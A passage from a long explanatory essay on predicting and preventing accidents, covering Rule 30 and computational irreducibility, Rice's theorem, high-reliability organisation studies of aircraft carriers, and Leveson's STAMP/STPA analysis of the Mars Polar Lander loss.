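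| t = 1000 | 1111101000 |
| k = 40 | 0000101000 |
| k = 41 | 0000101001 |

In binary, both 1s in 40 line up with 1s in 1000, so that cell is black. The last 1 in 41 lines up with a 0, so that cell is white. The comparison uses ten digits and avoids computing a thousand rows. It also gives the number of black cells in the row, 2⁶ = 64, because 1000 has six 1s.

Nobody has found anything like this for Rule 30. The obvious way to find the centre cell of row n is to fill in the rows from the top, which takes on the order of n² cell updates, or about a million for row 1,000. The pattern has regular stripes on its left side, but the column below the starting cell looks random.

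In ordinary arithmetic, Rule 30 adds the three cells and the product of the centre and right cells, and makes the new cell black if the total is odd. Wolfram remarks that all the complexity seems to come from that one product. Without it the rule becomes Rule 150, which also has a shortcut. Counting the starting row as row 1, the cell next to the centre in row n is black if n written in binary ends in an odd number of zeros.

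### What people have proved about Rule 30

In 2019 Wolfram offered $30,000 for answers to three questions about the centre column of Rule 30. Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler's *Rule 30*, a page on a personal website about unsolved problems, listed all three as open in October 2026.

Wolfram asked whether the centre column of Rule 30 ever starts to repeat. It doesn't in the first billion steps, but that proves little. He found another automaton, with four colours, whose centre column looks random for 251 steps and then keeps a single colour for at least a million. Erica Jen proved in 1986 that no two columns of the Rule 30 pattern can both become periodic. In the preprint *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30*, Condrey (2026) proves that no column can settle on one colour for ever. Neither proof rules out a single column settling into a longer repeating pattern, such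 as alternating black and white.

He also asked whether black and white occur equally often in the long run. The first billion cells contain 500,025,038 black ones and 499,974,962 white ones. If a fair coin sets the colour of every cell in the starting row, the two colours are provably equally likely from then on. Nobody knows how to extend that result to a starting row with only one black cell.

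The remaining question, which bears on irreducibility, is whether finding the nth cell takes at least about n steps of work. Wolfram has looked for shortcuts with statistical tests and neural networks and found none. The Rule 150 trick needs only a tiny machine that reads the binary digits of n from right to left and stores a few facts. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026), another preprint, shows that a machine of that type for the Rule 30 column would need at least 8,191 internal states. A machine that large, or one of a different type, might still work. According to *Diagonal Bases and Diagonal Periods of Elementary Cellular Automata* (2026), even a method that needed noticeably fewer than n² updates would be of interest.

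The standard illustration of computational irreducibility is a conjecture. Wolfram strongly suspects it is true, but says that proofs of this kind are very hard to find and that the known ones mostly establish weak limits, such as that one must at least read the digits of n. Rule 110, by contrast, has been proved able to carry out any computation that a computer can, given a suitable starting row. But Wolfram points out that this does not establish how hard it is to predict Rule 110 from one particular start.

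### A fact about the world or about us

Philosophers disagree about whether weak emergence belongs to the system or to the people studying it. Bedau says it belongs to the system, because his definition depends on whether a derivation without simulation exists, not on whether anybody has found one. A being with unlimited powers of calculation would simulate faster than a person but would still have to simulate. Huneman (2008), in *Emergence Made Ontological?*, agrees that the matter is objective. He defines emergence as the incompressibility of a simulation, and argues that whether a process can be compressed doesn't depend on anyone's cognitive abilities. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports Wilson's 2013 objection that a concept built on what nobody can derive can only describe the limits of knowledge.

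Bedau and Huneman seem right about the concept, because whether a shortcut to the Rule 30 column exists doesn't depend on people, just as whether a given number is prime doesn't. Wilson's objection has more force against the way people use the concept. Someone who calls the column weakly emergent today is reporting that the search for a shortcut has failed so far. Bedau writes "as far as anyone knows" even about the R pentomino.

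It is also unclear what counts as a simulation. A program can store blocks of the grid it has already computed and reuse them when they recur, which lets it skip many steps on a regular pattern. Some philosophers treat emergence as a matter of degree, measured by how much simulation a derivation needs.

An engineer without a shortcut for predicting a system's behaviour has to run the system or a model of it, whichever side is right. The dispute matters more to anyone who claims that certain accidents will *always* escape analysis, because better methods can remove ignorance, and nobody yet knows how much of the difficulty is due to ignorance.

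### What Rice's theorem rules out

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no method can tell, for every computer program, whether it will eventually stop. The result also applies to the Game of Life, because Conway showed how to build a general-purpose computer out of gliders. So no method can tell, for every starting pattern, whether it will ever settle down.

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice extended Turing's result to nearly everything people might want to know about what a program does. He proved that if some programs have a certain property of behaviour and others lack it, no method can decide correctly, for every program, whether the program has that property. Behaviour here means the outputs a program gives for its inputs.

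No checker can take any control program and correctly report whether it will ever open a relief valve. For any program M, one can write a second program that runs M, ignores its output, and then opens the valve. The second program opens the valve if and only if M stops, so the checker could be used to determine whether any given program stops. Turing proved that no general method can do this.

The theorem is about a single method that handles every program and always answers, so it leaves a lot of room:

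- An engineer can prove things about one particular program. If a program contains no command that opens the valve, it will never open the valve.
- A checker can sometimes answer "don't know". She can refuse to install any program that gets this answer, at the price of refusing some harmless ones.
- The theorem assumes unlimited memory. A controller with fixed memory has a finite number of states, so in principle somebody could check them all. This is rarely much comfort, since one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states.

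Engineers can also write a reactor's program so that it is easy to check, rather than having to run an arbitrary one.

### Predicting an outcome and proving a bound

Hazard analysis seldom requires predicting the exact outcome. An analyst wants to know whether the system can reach a hazardous state, and she can sometimes answer that without knowing its behaviour in detail.

Rule 30 illustrates the difference. Suppose it starts from a single black cell, and a hazard occurs if the cell 1,001 places to the right of that cell turns black within the first 1,000 steps. If a cell and its two neighbours are white, the cell stays white at the next step, because 0 XOR (0 OR 0) = 0. Black can therefore spread by at most one cell per side at each step, so it cannot reach the hazardous cell in 1,000 steps. This short proof would still hold if Rule 30 were shown to be computationally irreducible.

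A bound can be proved even for the centre column, which nobody can forecast. Condrey proves that if every black cell lies within w places of the centre, the centre cell can keep one colour for at most w + 2 consecutive rows, counting the current one. By step 1,000 the pattern reaches 1,000 places to each side, so a run of one colour starting at that step lasts at most 1,002 rows. Actual runs are probably far shorter.

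The heated tank works the same way. Nobody can predict where each bubble will be, but boiling away a kilogram of water takes about 2.26 megajoules, so a three-kilowatt heater produces only about five kilograms of steam an hour, wherever the bubbles are. A relief valve that can pass ten kilograms an hour will keep up. System-safety engineers base their methods on limits of this kind, which they call safety constraints.

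Irreducibility is a problem when no provable bound rules out the hazard. If the hazard occurs when the *centre* cell is black at step one million, the only known way to foresee it is to compute the rows up to that step. A computer can do this beforehand for one known starting state. But a plant can start from many states, and without a shortcut each one takes longer to check and may need its own run. Thirty parts that can each work or fail have about a billion combinations, which at one second per run would take one computer 34 years, or a thousand computers 12 days.

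### Coarser questions

A prediction can leave out detail and still be more informative than a bare bound on the outcome. Israeli and Goldenfeld (2004), in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, tested how far such predictions can go on all 256 simple rules. They grouped neighbouring cells into blocks of N, replaced each block with a single cell according to a fixed scheme, and looked for a new rule that predicts later coarse rows from earlier ones alone. For every possible starting row, running the original rule for N steps and then coarsening the result had to give exactly the same row as coarsening first and running the new rule for one step.

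They succeeded with 240 of the 256 rules. Rule 146, for example, produces a pattern that looks random and may be irreducible. They replaced each block of three cells with a black cell if all three were black, and with a white one otherwise. The coarse picture then follows Rule 128, under which a cell is black only if all three cells above it are black. Black regions shrink steadily from both ends, so it is easy to calculate when they will vanish.

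This result is useful to a safety analyst. Under Rule 146, a cell turns black only if all three cells above it are black, or if only the left or only the right one is. Checking the cases by hand shows that three black cells in a row can arise only beneath five black cells in a row. If three in a row were the hazard, a system that started without one would never develop one, however irregular the rest of the pattern looked.

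Rule 110, which can carry out any computation, also has a coarse version, though Israeli and Goldenfeld call it trivial. The sequence 0 1 0 1 0 can appear in the starting row, but the rule never produces it. When they colour blocks with that sequence black and all others white, the coarse picture is entirely white after one step. This result is almost uninformative as physics. But much of a hazard analyst's aim is to show that a system can never enter a given state, and that is possible here even though no method can predict the system's general behaviour.

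Rule 30 was among the 16 rules that Israeli and Goldenfeld could not coarse-grain, and they did not know whether the cause was limited computing power or something deeper. Their search covered transitions between the simple rules with blocks of up to four cells. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, extended it to blocks of seven and found 56 new pairs in which one rule gives a coarse picture of another. They estimated that the original method would have needed about 10²⁷ years for blocks of seven, so a good simplification can exist and still take a huge amount of computation to find. They also left open how anyone could prove that a search had found every coarse version.

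Behaviour is harder to bound in plants than in automata. An automaton follows exactly the rule its inventor wrote down, so a bound proved from that rule cannot fail. The bound on steam from the tank holds only if the valve opens, the pipe stays clear and the heater is the only source of heat, and any of these conditions can turn out to be false. Proving a bound for a trained neural network is harder still, because its rule is a large set of numbers that nobody wrote.

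The other difficulty is that a coarse description has to stay accurate in every state, including rare ones. The operators at Three Mile Island used the pressuriser level to judge how much water was in the core. That summary would have failed Israeli and Goldenfeld's test, because it became inaccurate once steam pockets formed in the reactor. The operators had no such test, and the summary was wrong when they most needed it.

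## High-reliability theory: catching failures nobody predicted

A technician who smells burning beside the heated tank can switch off the power before she knows what is burning. She only has to know how the room normally smells and that a tank without power is harmless. In the 1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began using cases like this to answer Perrow. They argued that safety depends less on predicting failures than on noticing them while they are small. Their evidence came from high-reliability organisations, which run hazardous operations for long periods with very few serious accidents.

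### Aboard the carriers

The political scientist Todd La Porte, the psychologist Karlene Roberts and the physicist Gene Rochlin started the project, and the organisational theorist Karl Weick soon joined them, as Roberts recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*. According to Bourrier's *The legacy of the theory of high reliability organizations* (2011), they first concluded, much as Perrow had, that organisations working under such conditions would sooner or later fail. Yet a few were doing far better. The team chose to study the federal air traffic control system, the electricity operations of Pacific Gas and Electric in California, and peacetime flying from two Navy aircraft carriers, the *Enterprise* and the *Carl Vinson*. They later added a nuclear plant, Diablo Canyon.

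For three years the three researchers joined the carriers at sea for five to ten days at a time. One might work on the flight deck while another watched the bridge and the third was in the tower, learning how to launch and recover aircraft. They typed up their notes every few hours when the pace allowed. Bourrier admires the project but complains that the group published little else about its methods.

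An aircraft carrier launches and lands jets on a short, moving deck, close to fuel and live bombs. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, report that half the officers leave each year and almost the whole crew changes about every forty months. They thought probably nobody in the Navy knew every task involved. The written procedures were a "book of historical errors", which told people what to avoid but not how to make the whole ship work. Crews learned that by practising at sea.

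Landing on an aircraft carrier shows the method best. A plane's tailhook catches a cable stretched across the deck, and engines below deck brake the cable. Four teams in separate compartments set the four engines by hand for each plane's weight and speed. If a team sets its engine for a heavier plane, the cable can tear the hook out, and if it sets the engine for a lighter one, the plane can roll off the deck into the sea. As many as a dozen people around the ship listen while others call out and repeat the settings. Experienced listeners react almost instantly to anything that doesn't fit what they expect to hear, even though they don't follow every word.

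In April 1987 the *Enterprise* made its 250,000th landing of this kind, which meant about a million engine settings, and its records showed no aircraft lost to a wrong setting. Long-serving crew thought the whole fleet had made six or seven serious wrong settings in twenty years, and the team put the rate at about one in a million. But the Navy did not record mistakes that somebody corrected in time, so the figures show that very few errors got through, but not how many the listeners caught.

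Anyone on the flight deck, however junior, can halt flying without asking a superior, and must do so if they see danger. Nobody punishes them if they turn out to be wrong.

Perrow doubted that an organisation could be centralised and decentralised at once. The carrier has a steep formal hierarchy, but during flying people act on what they know, and officers settle the next day's plan by arguing, taking it to a superior only when they get stuck. Weick proposed in 1987 that shared training makes this possible. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) summarises his argument that people who have absorbed the same expectations will respond to a crisis in much the same way, so their superiors can let them act on their own.

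Rochlin and his colleagues also observed a carrier whose training period the Navy had cut by two weeks to save money. The crew had to finish training in the middle of a demanding exercise. They managed, but the team judged that the risks to people and equipment were visibly higher. This judgement was made by eye and covers only one ship, but it is the closest the article comes to comparing a crew that followed the usual routine with one that couldn't.

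Air traffic controllers and grid operators work in calmer conditions, with long training and stable, experienced teams. Controllers keep aircraft five miles apart, which leaves room for mistakes. La Porte and Paula Consolini reported in 1991 that the organisations they studied trained everyone, regardless of rank, to take responsibility for any problem they saw until they solved it or someone better able to solve it took over.

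### Five processes

In 1999 Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld tried to describe what people in such organisations do from moment to moment. They called it collective mindfulness and broke it down into five processes, which Ellis lists in *Weick's understanding of mindfulness*. Three help people anticipate trouble, in the sense of spotting it early, and the other two help them contain trouble that has already begun.

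*Preoccupation with failure* means treating a small fault as possible evidence of a bigger one. *Organizing for Reliable Work*, a summary from the Finnish transport agency Traficom, describes people who "assume that each day will be a bad day". If a refinery pump keeps breaking down, they find out why before replacing it. They also study near misses.

*Reluctance to simplify* means keeping more than one explanation open. On the carriers, young officers arrive with new ideas and old chiefs defend the established way, so they repeatedly debate even standard procedures. The shift supervisor at Three Mile Island simplified when he attributed the high temperature of the pipe beyond the relief valve to leftover heat.

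*Sensitivity to operations* means paying attention to what is happening now, regardless of the plan. The dozen listeners do this during a landing, as do the people in the carrier's combat centre who are there "just watching" others work.

*Commitment to resilience* means preparing to cope with trouble without knowing what kind it will be. Most carrier officers have learned several jobs and can take over from one another. The Navy also runs some units below capacity so they can take on the work of one that breaks down.

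*Deference to expertise* means that the person who knows most about a problem makes the decision, whatever their rank, as when a deckhand halts flying.

An essay on the blog Understanding Society, *High reliability organizations* (2019), points out that somebody could rate organisations on these five processes before any serious failure. If the well-rated ones went on to have fewer accidents, that would be far better evidence than the case studies. The ratings would have to be repeated, because the processes can decay. Traficom admits that constant worry is hard to keep up. *Revisiting high-reliability organizing* (2018) argues that research in this field oversimplifies the factors that undermine its own recommendations.

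### Anticipation, resilience and precursors

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky used "anticipation" more narrowly. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), it meant predicting particular dangers and preventing them before they do harm, while resilience was the ability to cope with dangers once they appear and to recover from them. The owner of the heated tank anticipates if she fits a second relief valve. She builds resilience if she trains the technician in first aid, keeps a spare heater and puts some money aside. The second valve helps only if the tank overheats, whereas the money will help after almost any mishap. Wildavsky concluded that people should rely more on resilience when they can't tell which danger is coming, and that they learn to be safe largely by trial and error.

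The Berkeley researchers couldn't accept trial and error as a general method, because for some organisations a single error could destroy the whole industry. Weick argued that such organisations learn from stories, simulations and imagined accidents instead. Dulac and colleagues object that this sounds like less rigorous hazard analysis. That seems fair about the stories, but less so about the carrier's listeners, who react to anything odd, whether or not anybody has told a story about it.

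Emery Roe and Paul Schulman, a member of the Berkeley group, later studied the control room that runs most of California's power grid. *High Reliability Management* (2008) describes operators who cannot keep conditions steady because supply and demand keep changing. Nuclear plant staff try never to enter a condition that could lead to an accident, which Roe and Schulman call a precursor. Grid operators often find themselves in one, and their skill lies in getting out before it causes a blackout.

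How they do so depends on how fast conditions are changing and how many ways they have to balance the grid:

| | Many options | Few options |
|---|---|---|
| **Calm conditions** | Hold reserves "just in case" | Impose one solution, "just this way" |
| **Volatile conditions** | Assemble a solution "just in time" | Patch things up "just for now" |

The bottom right-hand corner is the most dangerous, because a quick fix there can cause the next problem. Operators can get out of it by declaring an emergency and ordering large customers to use less power, which forces conditions to stabilise.

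The operators Roe and Schulman studied need to know how much room for manoeuvre they have left. They can see it shrinking whatever the cause, so they don't need to guess which generator will trip next.

### What noticing depends on

A carrier's flight deck suits this way of working. Trouble usually shows early, as a wrong word on the radio or a plane in the wrong place, and there is normally a moment to react. A pilot who cannot land safely can circle and try again. Crews have also done the same job thousands of times, with technology that changes slowly.

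People can catch a failure only if they see a sign of it and change what they are doing. SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, describes a 2004 blow-out at Snorre A, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea. The operator knew that the casing of one well had been damaged since December 2003, and had shut the well in. Eleven months later, a crew was working on the well so that the company could reuse its slot on the seabed. They lost control of it, gas escaped through the damaged casing, and the sea began to bubble beneath the platform, which had 261 people on board.

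People easily overlook the need for a known safe state. Leveson and colleagues point out that a junior sailor can stop a landing but cannot order one. He doesn't need to know what is happening elsewhere on the ship, because stopping is nearly always safe when there is little other traffic. Stopping may not be safe at a busy airport, where pilots who broke off a landing have come too close to aircraft taking off on a crossing runway. Each pilot was right to avoid the danger in front of him, but only somebody who could see both runways, or had designed the procedures for them, could deal with the danger from the aircraft taking off.

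The operators at Three Mile Island had no option they knew to be safe, so they would not have known what to stop if their instructions had been to "stop if in doubt".

People also need to understand the technology well enough to interpret what they notice. La Porte and Consolini wrote that the organisations they studied worked with "nearly full knowledge of the technical aspects of operations". Leveson and colleagues reply that if knowledge is that good, ordinary safety engineering can lower the risk fairly easily, and that Perrow was concerned with systems where it isn't. Rochlin and colleagues say that nobody on a carrier knows every task, but that is a gap in knowledge of who does what, while the physics of stopping a plane with a cable is well understood.

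Dulac and colleagues offer the space shuttle as the opposite case. Engineers had known for two decades that foam broke off its external tank during launch, but they had never fully understood why or managed to stop it, and they had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. The shuttle had over 4,000 components whose failure could destroy it, some of them with backups, and at any time over 3,000 waivers allowed it to fly with unresolved problems. In 2003 foam struck *Columbia* during launch, and the shuttle broke up on its return to Earth.

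### Chosen for their success

In 1990 Roberts proposed that an organisation is highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but did not. Dulac and colleagues think almost any organisation would meet this test. For example, a hypothetical airline with 1,000 flights a day that crashed once every 20,000 flights would meet it while losing a plane every twenty days. Dulac and colleagues would prefer to use accident rates for a given activity over a given period, and they say carrier landings compare badly with many other hazardous activities by that measure.

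Carriers have become safer. Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* quotes Navy figures of 776 aircraft destroyed in 1954 and seven in 2015. But these are totals for naval aircraft, not adjusted for how much the Navy flew. Between those years the Navy adopted better decks, landing aids and radar as well as better habits, so the totals cannot separate the effect of attentive crews from the effect of the equipment.

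Leveson and colleagues make the same criticism of the whole project. If researchers look only at organisations with good records, they can't tell whether the practices they see caused those records. Unsafe organisations may hold the same meetings and repeat the same settings aloud. Bourrier confirms that the team decided in advance which organisations counted as highly reliable and never meant to take a larger sample. Rochlin came to regret the label "high-reliability", which sounded like an absolute standard, and would have preferred "reliability-seeking". He also said the group had not gone to these organisations to make them work better. Much of the later advice to hospitals and companies therefore rests on fieldwork that the researchers did not design for that purpose.

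Another complaint is that the chosen organisations rarely had to trade safety for anything else. A carrier in peacetime can cancel flying in bad weather without losing much, whereas a factory has orders to fill. Before the *Columbia* accident, NASA gave shuttle staff screensavers that counted down the seconds to a construction deadline on the space station. The only programme Leveson and colleagues found that always puts safety first is the US Navy's SUBSAFE, which is responsible for keeping submarines watertight. In 45 years no submarine was lost because its hull gave way. But safety rarely conflicts with the mission there, because a flooded submarine cannot carry out its mission.

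Leveson and colleagues overstate this for carriers, since the carrier study records conflicts. The Navy shortened that training period to save money, ships carried more aircraft than was comfortable because they might need them in combat, and Rochlin and colleagues worried that officers were reluctant to admit they weren't ready. There is also no good evidence of how carriers perform in wartime. The *Enterprise* ran aground on a rock off San Diego, and although Dulac and colleagues cite this as a sign of combat stress, Rochlin and colleagues suspect that a difficult exercise was partly to blame. Dulac and colleagues' other example is the shooting down of an Iranian airliner by the *Vincennes*, a cruiser rather than a carrier.

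Local decisions can also combine to cause a disaster without anyone on the spot being careless. Before a ferry capsized off the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987, different people had made decisions about its design, the harbour, cargo, passengers and timetable. Each decision could look reasonable to the person who made it, but none of these people could see how the decisions fitted together. Bourrier found that workers departed from procedure often at some nuclear plants and hardly at all at others, depending on how the plant was organised. She asks how anyone can tell good departures from bad ones, and according to Leveson and colleagues, people usually can't until afterwards.

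In 1993 Sagan published a book on accidents with nuclear weapons that set the two theories against each other, and the following year a journal asked both sides to respond. La Porte denied that there was any contest and described his group's research as a continuation of Perrow's. Perrow disagreed, and also accused the Berkeley researchers of growing too close to the people they studied. The carrier article gives him some support, since it appeared in a Navy journal, calls the Navy a "gracious host" and argues that carriers need a minimum budget for time at sea. But Perrow and Sagan worked mostly from documents written after something had gone wrong. A collection of accidents can't show how often crews catch a strange combination of failures in time, because those cases don't end in accidents.

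La Porte was right that the theories conflict less than Sagan suggested. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers divided the sky into separate sectors and kept aircraft well apart. It is loosely coupled, as Dulac and colleagues observe, so its success fits Perrow's theory and doesn't help anyone running a tightly coupled system.

### What people can catch in time

Early detection works best for hazards that analysts miss because there are too many combinations to check. A sailor who hears a wrong engine setting doesn't have to know whether tiredness, noise or a misread number caused it, because the same response works for all three. For the same reason, detection can work for events that nobody can calculate in advance, if they build up visibly and people have a way out.

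Downer's warning that the fatal irregularity looks like all the harmless ones still applies. A crew can avoid having to tell them apart by reacting to every irregularity, but only if each reaction takes little time. Suppose a plant has 1,000 irregularities a year, one of which would grow into an accident. If each calls for an hour's pause, the plant loses 1,000 of the year's 8,760 hours, or about 11%. If each calls for a twelve-hour shutdown, the total is 12,000 hours, which is more than a year. The staff must then predict which irregularities they can safely ignore.

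Hidden interactions are harder to catch, but not always impossible. At Three Mile Island the stuck valve leaked for over two hours, plenty of time to close the backup valve. If Perrow is right that someone new to the problem ended the leak, the Berkeley group would recommend that remedy, but it came too late to save the core. An instrument that measured the water in the core would probably have helped more than extra vigilance.

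The method fails more completely when people hold false beliefs, because they notice only what departs from their idea of normal. If everybody believes that the tank's steel is sound, they have no reason to look for a crack growing inside it. Extra listeners don't help when they share a mistake, just as backup parts don't help when a single cause disables them all. If the crew has identified the wrong type of plane, every setting the listeners hear will match the others, and none of them will notice anything odd.

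Some accidents happen without any component failing, so there is no failure for operators to notice. NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander in 1999 during its descent to the planet. Leveson and colleagues explain that its legs produced a brief false signal when they unfolded, as engineers knew they would. The software treated the signal as a landing, as its specification required, and switched off the engines while the craft was still in the air. The legs and the software both worked as designed. Radio signals take minutes to travel between Mars and Earth, so controllers could not have intervened, and only the lander's designers could have prevented the crash.

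## System safety engineering: controlling interactions instead of listing failures

Only its designers could have saved the Mars Polar Lander, and system safety engineers study what designers can do to prevent such losses. Their field developed in the American defence and aerospace industries in the 1960s, after engineers had repeatedly missed problems in how parts worked together until it was too late. Its best-known theorist, Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), is one of Perrow's sharper critics but accepts much of his theory.

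### What Leveson accepts

Leveson (2004), in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, agrees with Perrow that engineers now build systems whose possible interactions nobody can thoroughly plan, understand, anticipate or guard against. She blames much of this on software and what she calls its "curse of flexibility". The strength and weight of metal limit how complicated a mechanical controller can become, but software has no such physical limits, so people easily write programs whose behaviour they can't work out for every condition.

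She doesn't think such ignorance has to last. In the first half of the nineteenth century, high-pressure steam engines often exploded. Engineers added safety devices, but these didn't help because nobody properly understood how pressure built up in a boiler or how corrosion weakened it. Once they understood, accident rates fell quickly. The example supports her only up to a point, because a boiler has few parts and its makers didn't understand how those parts behaved, whereas a plant's designers may know every part well and still miss how the parts could combine.

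### Complexity as a choice

Perrow treats complexity and coupling largely as features of a technology, but Leveson and colleagues argue that engineers choose them. Scientists study systems that already exist, while engineers design new ones. A reactor's designer cannot stop fission from producing heat, but she decides how many functions each pipe and control serves. Leveson and colleagues suspect that Perrow generalised from American nuclear power, where the authorities had historically mandated one basic design. They also say that he misplaces whole industries on his chart of complexity and coupling, such as space missions, whose designers prefer conservative, loosely coupled designs.

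Their other objection concerns redundancy. They accept that backups add complexity and encourage risk-taking, and Leveson gives examples of her own. When NASA flight-tested an experimental aircraft with two versions of its control software, every software problem came from the program that managed the two versions. But she and her colleagues rank redundancy among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safe. They would rather remove a hazard, or make it much less likely by other means.

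The heated tank illustrates three ways to control interactions. Its owner could use substitution, which means replacing something dangerous with something that isn't. An open tank, for example, can't build up enough pressure to burst. She could use decoupling by running the relief valve's pipe outdoors, so that boiling water no longer affects anyone standing beside the tank. Or she could fit an interlock, a device that blocks an action unless some condition holds. A switch on the inlet valve could cut the heater's power whenever the valve is open, so it would no longer matter that cold water washes over the thermostat's sensor.

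The interlock is one more part that can fail, which is Perrow's worry about every safeguard. But the designer can choose a switch that usually fails by cutting the power, which leaves the technician with cold water. An open tank has fewer parts than a closed one and no relief valve to rust.

The same choice arises in nuclear processing, where two vessels of radioactive solution can start a chain reaction if somebody puts them too close together. Managers can train workers to keep the vessels apart. *System safety*, another essay on the blog Understanding Society, suggests storing the solution in containers that cannot come close to each other.

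Dulac and colleagues go too far when they say that redundancy is the only engineering solution Perrow considers, since he also recommended rebuilding dangerous plants with simpler interactions and more slack. They concede this a few lines later by crediting him with pointing the way to safer designs. Their real disagreement with Perrow is about how often redesign is possible at an acceptable price. Leveson's side says that simpler, decoupled designs can "usually" achieve the same basic goals, but doesn't count cases.

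### A craft lost with every part working

Perrow's system accidents begin with failures. Leveson argues that this leaves out a growing class of accidents in which nothing fails, as with the heated tank's misplaced sensor. She has called these component interaction accidents, and reliable parts don't prevent them. Leveson and colleagues mention that even reactors of the Chernobyl design have a calculated average of 10,000 years between failures.

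Her usual example is the Mars Polar Lander, which sent no data during its descent on 3 December 1999. According to the *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which managed the mission for NASA, a board of investigators worked out the probable cause from tests of the legs and the software. The board had "little doubt" about it but couldn't rule out other causes.

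The lander had three legs, each with a magnetic sensor that signalled when the foot touched the ground. The legs unfolded about 1,500 metres up, while the craft still hung from its parachute, and the jolt could set off a sensor for a few hundredths of a second. The software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds and recorded a touchdown if it received the signal twice in a row. It could not act on that record until the radar showed a height of 40 metres. It then checked whether any sensor was signalling, to ignore broken ones. The jolt had ended about a minute earlier, so every sensor passed. But the software had never erased the record of a touchdown, so it switched off the engines.

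The lander was then falling at about 13 metres per second, and gravity on Mars adds 3.7 metres per second every second. After another 40 metres its speed would have been

√(13² + 2 × 3.7 × 40) ≈ 22 metres per second

or about 50 miles an hour.

Engineers later unfolded the legs of a similar lander, built for a 2001 mission, at Martian temperatures. The false signals lasted 12, 26.5 and 7.3 milliseconds in one test and 16, 12 and 25 in another. A signal longer than 20 milliseconds always gave the software two readings in a row, and one shorter than 10 never did. In between, the result depended on timing, so a 12-millisecond signal had about one chance in five. Averaged over the six signals, a single leg had an even chance of recording a false touchdown. Any one leg could stop the engines, so if the legs behaved independently, the chance that at least one would do so was

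1 − (1/2)³ = 7/8

The designers had wanted any one leg to be able to stop the engines, so that a dead sensor or a tilted landing wouldn't leave them running. The extra sensors reduced that risk but made a premature shutdown more likely.

The software met its own specification but violated the specification for the whole lander, which said that the software must not use the sensors' data until the craft was close to the ground. Engineers left that requirement out when they wrote the software's specification. They kept another requirement, that the software should start reading the sensors early, to avoid the sudden changes in processor workload that had caused trouble on other missions. Leveson classes this as an error in passing the system's functions down to its parts. Making the legs, sensors or processor more reliable would not have corrected it.

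### Accidents as inadequate control

Fault trees and event trees describe accidents as chains of events, and Leveson thinks the choice of links is often arbitrary. In 1995 the pilot of an American Airlines jet approaching Cali, Colombia, asked for a route by way of a radio beacon called Rozo, then typed "R" into the navigation computer. That selected a different beacon near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards the mountains. Leveson lists seven explanations for the link between the request and the typing, from the crew skipping a check to the lack of a world standard for navigation databases. Each explains the events completely, so which one an investigator settles on may depend more on the investigator than on the crash.

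Her alternative is STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). Its basic concept is the safety constraint, a condition that a system's behaviour must always meet to stay out of a hazardous state. Constraints are enforced by controllers, which can be valves, programs, pilots, managers or regulators. A controller acts on a process, receives feedback, and relies on a model of the process, meaning whatever it has recorded or believes about the current state. In STAMP, an accident happens because the controls did not enforce the constraints, whether the trouble began with a broken part, an outside disturbance or an interaction between working parts.

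STAMP also applies to the people who build and run the system. The project had to put a lander on Mars for about half the cost of Mars Pathfinder, itself a low-cost mission. JPL's own team had about ten people, and much of the staff at Lockheed Martin, the contractor, worked 60-hour weeks. Engineers first saw the false signals in a test on 16 June 1997. Two weeks later, colleagues reviewed the landing code line by line without the engineer responsible for the sensors. In June 1998 a team unfolded the legs with the landing software running, but the software received no signals because the sensors were wired wrongly, following a mistake in a drawing. After correcting the wiring, the team pushed up on the feet by hand, saw the right response, and did not repeat the unfolding. JPL thought a repeat might have revealed the fault.

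### STPA on the engine cut-off

Leveson built a hazard analysis method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), on this model. It has four steps, and the lander's engine cut-off is a small enough example to work through all of them.

The loss to prevent is the loss of the mission. Two states are hazardous near the ground. The lander may be falling too fast for its height, or its engines may still be pushing after it has landed, which can tip it over. The first hazard leads to the constraint that the engines must not stop before a foot touches the ground, and the second to the constraint that they must stop within 50 milliseconds afterwards.

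The analyst draws the control structure, a diagram of the controllers with arrows for commands and feedback. The landing software commands the engines and receives feedback from the radar and leg sensors. The engineers at Lockheed Martin and JPL are above the software in the diagram. They send down requirements and should receive test results.

**Unsafe control actions.** The analyst takes each command and asks how it could create a hazard. STPA provides four ways:

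| Type | The command to stop the engines |
|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The lander is down, the engines run on, and it tips over |
| Given when it creates a hazard | The engines stop in mid-air |
| Given too early, too late or in the wrong order | The engines stop more than 50 milliseconds after the first foot touches |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | Not applicable, since this is a single command; it would apply to *firing* the engines |

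The analyst writes causal scenarios to explain why a controller might take each unsafe action. A lander's software could stop the engines in mid-air if a false sensor signal had made it record a touchdown. The sensor might give that signal if it was shaken, for example by the parachute opening, the engines starting or the legs unfolding. The remedy is a new requirement that the software discard any touchdown recorded above 40 metres. JPL concluded that a routine software test would have caught the fault if the written requirements had included protection against brief signals. The programmers of the 2001 lander fixed it with one line of code that resets the record before each new pair of readings.

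Going through the steps also rules out requiring more matching readings before the software accepts a touchdown. To ignore a 33-millisecond jolt, among the longest in the tests, the software would have needed five matching readings instead of two. Collecting them could take 50 milliseconds after a real touchdown, which is all the time the other constraint allows.

The right scenario is easy to find in hindsight, but the lander's history contains a fairer test. After NASA lost another Mars craft in September 1999, JPL asked more than fifty senior experts to draw a fault tree for the landing. Their tree included a premature signal from a touchdown sensor, so a conventional method had already found the dangerous event. Lockheed Martin then described how it had designed and tested the software, and the experts were satisfied. They missed the stored record, and STPA would have missed it too if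 its users had accepted the same description. STPA's advantage is that it directs analysts to ask how a controller's model of the system might be wrong, early enough for the answer to become a requirement.

### Fewer questions, not a finished list

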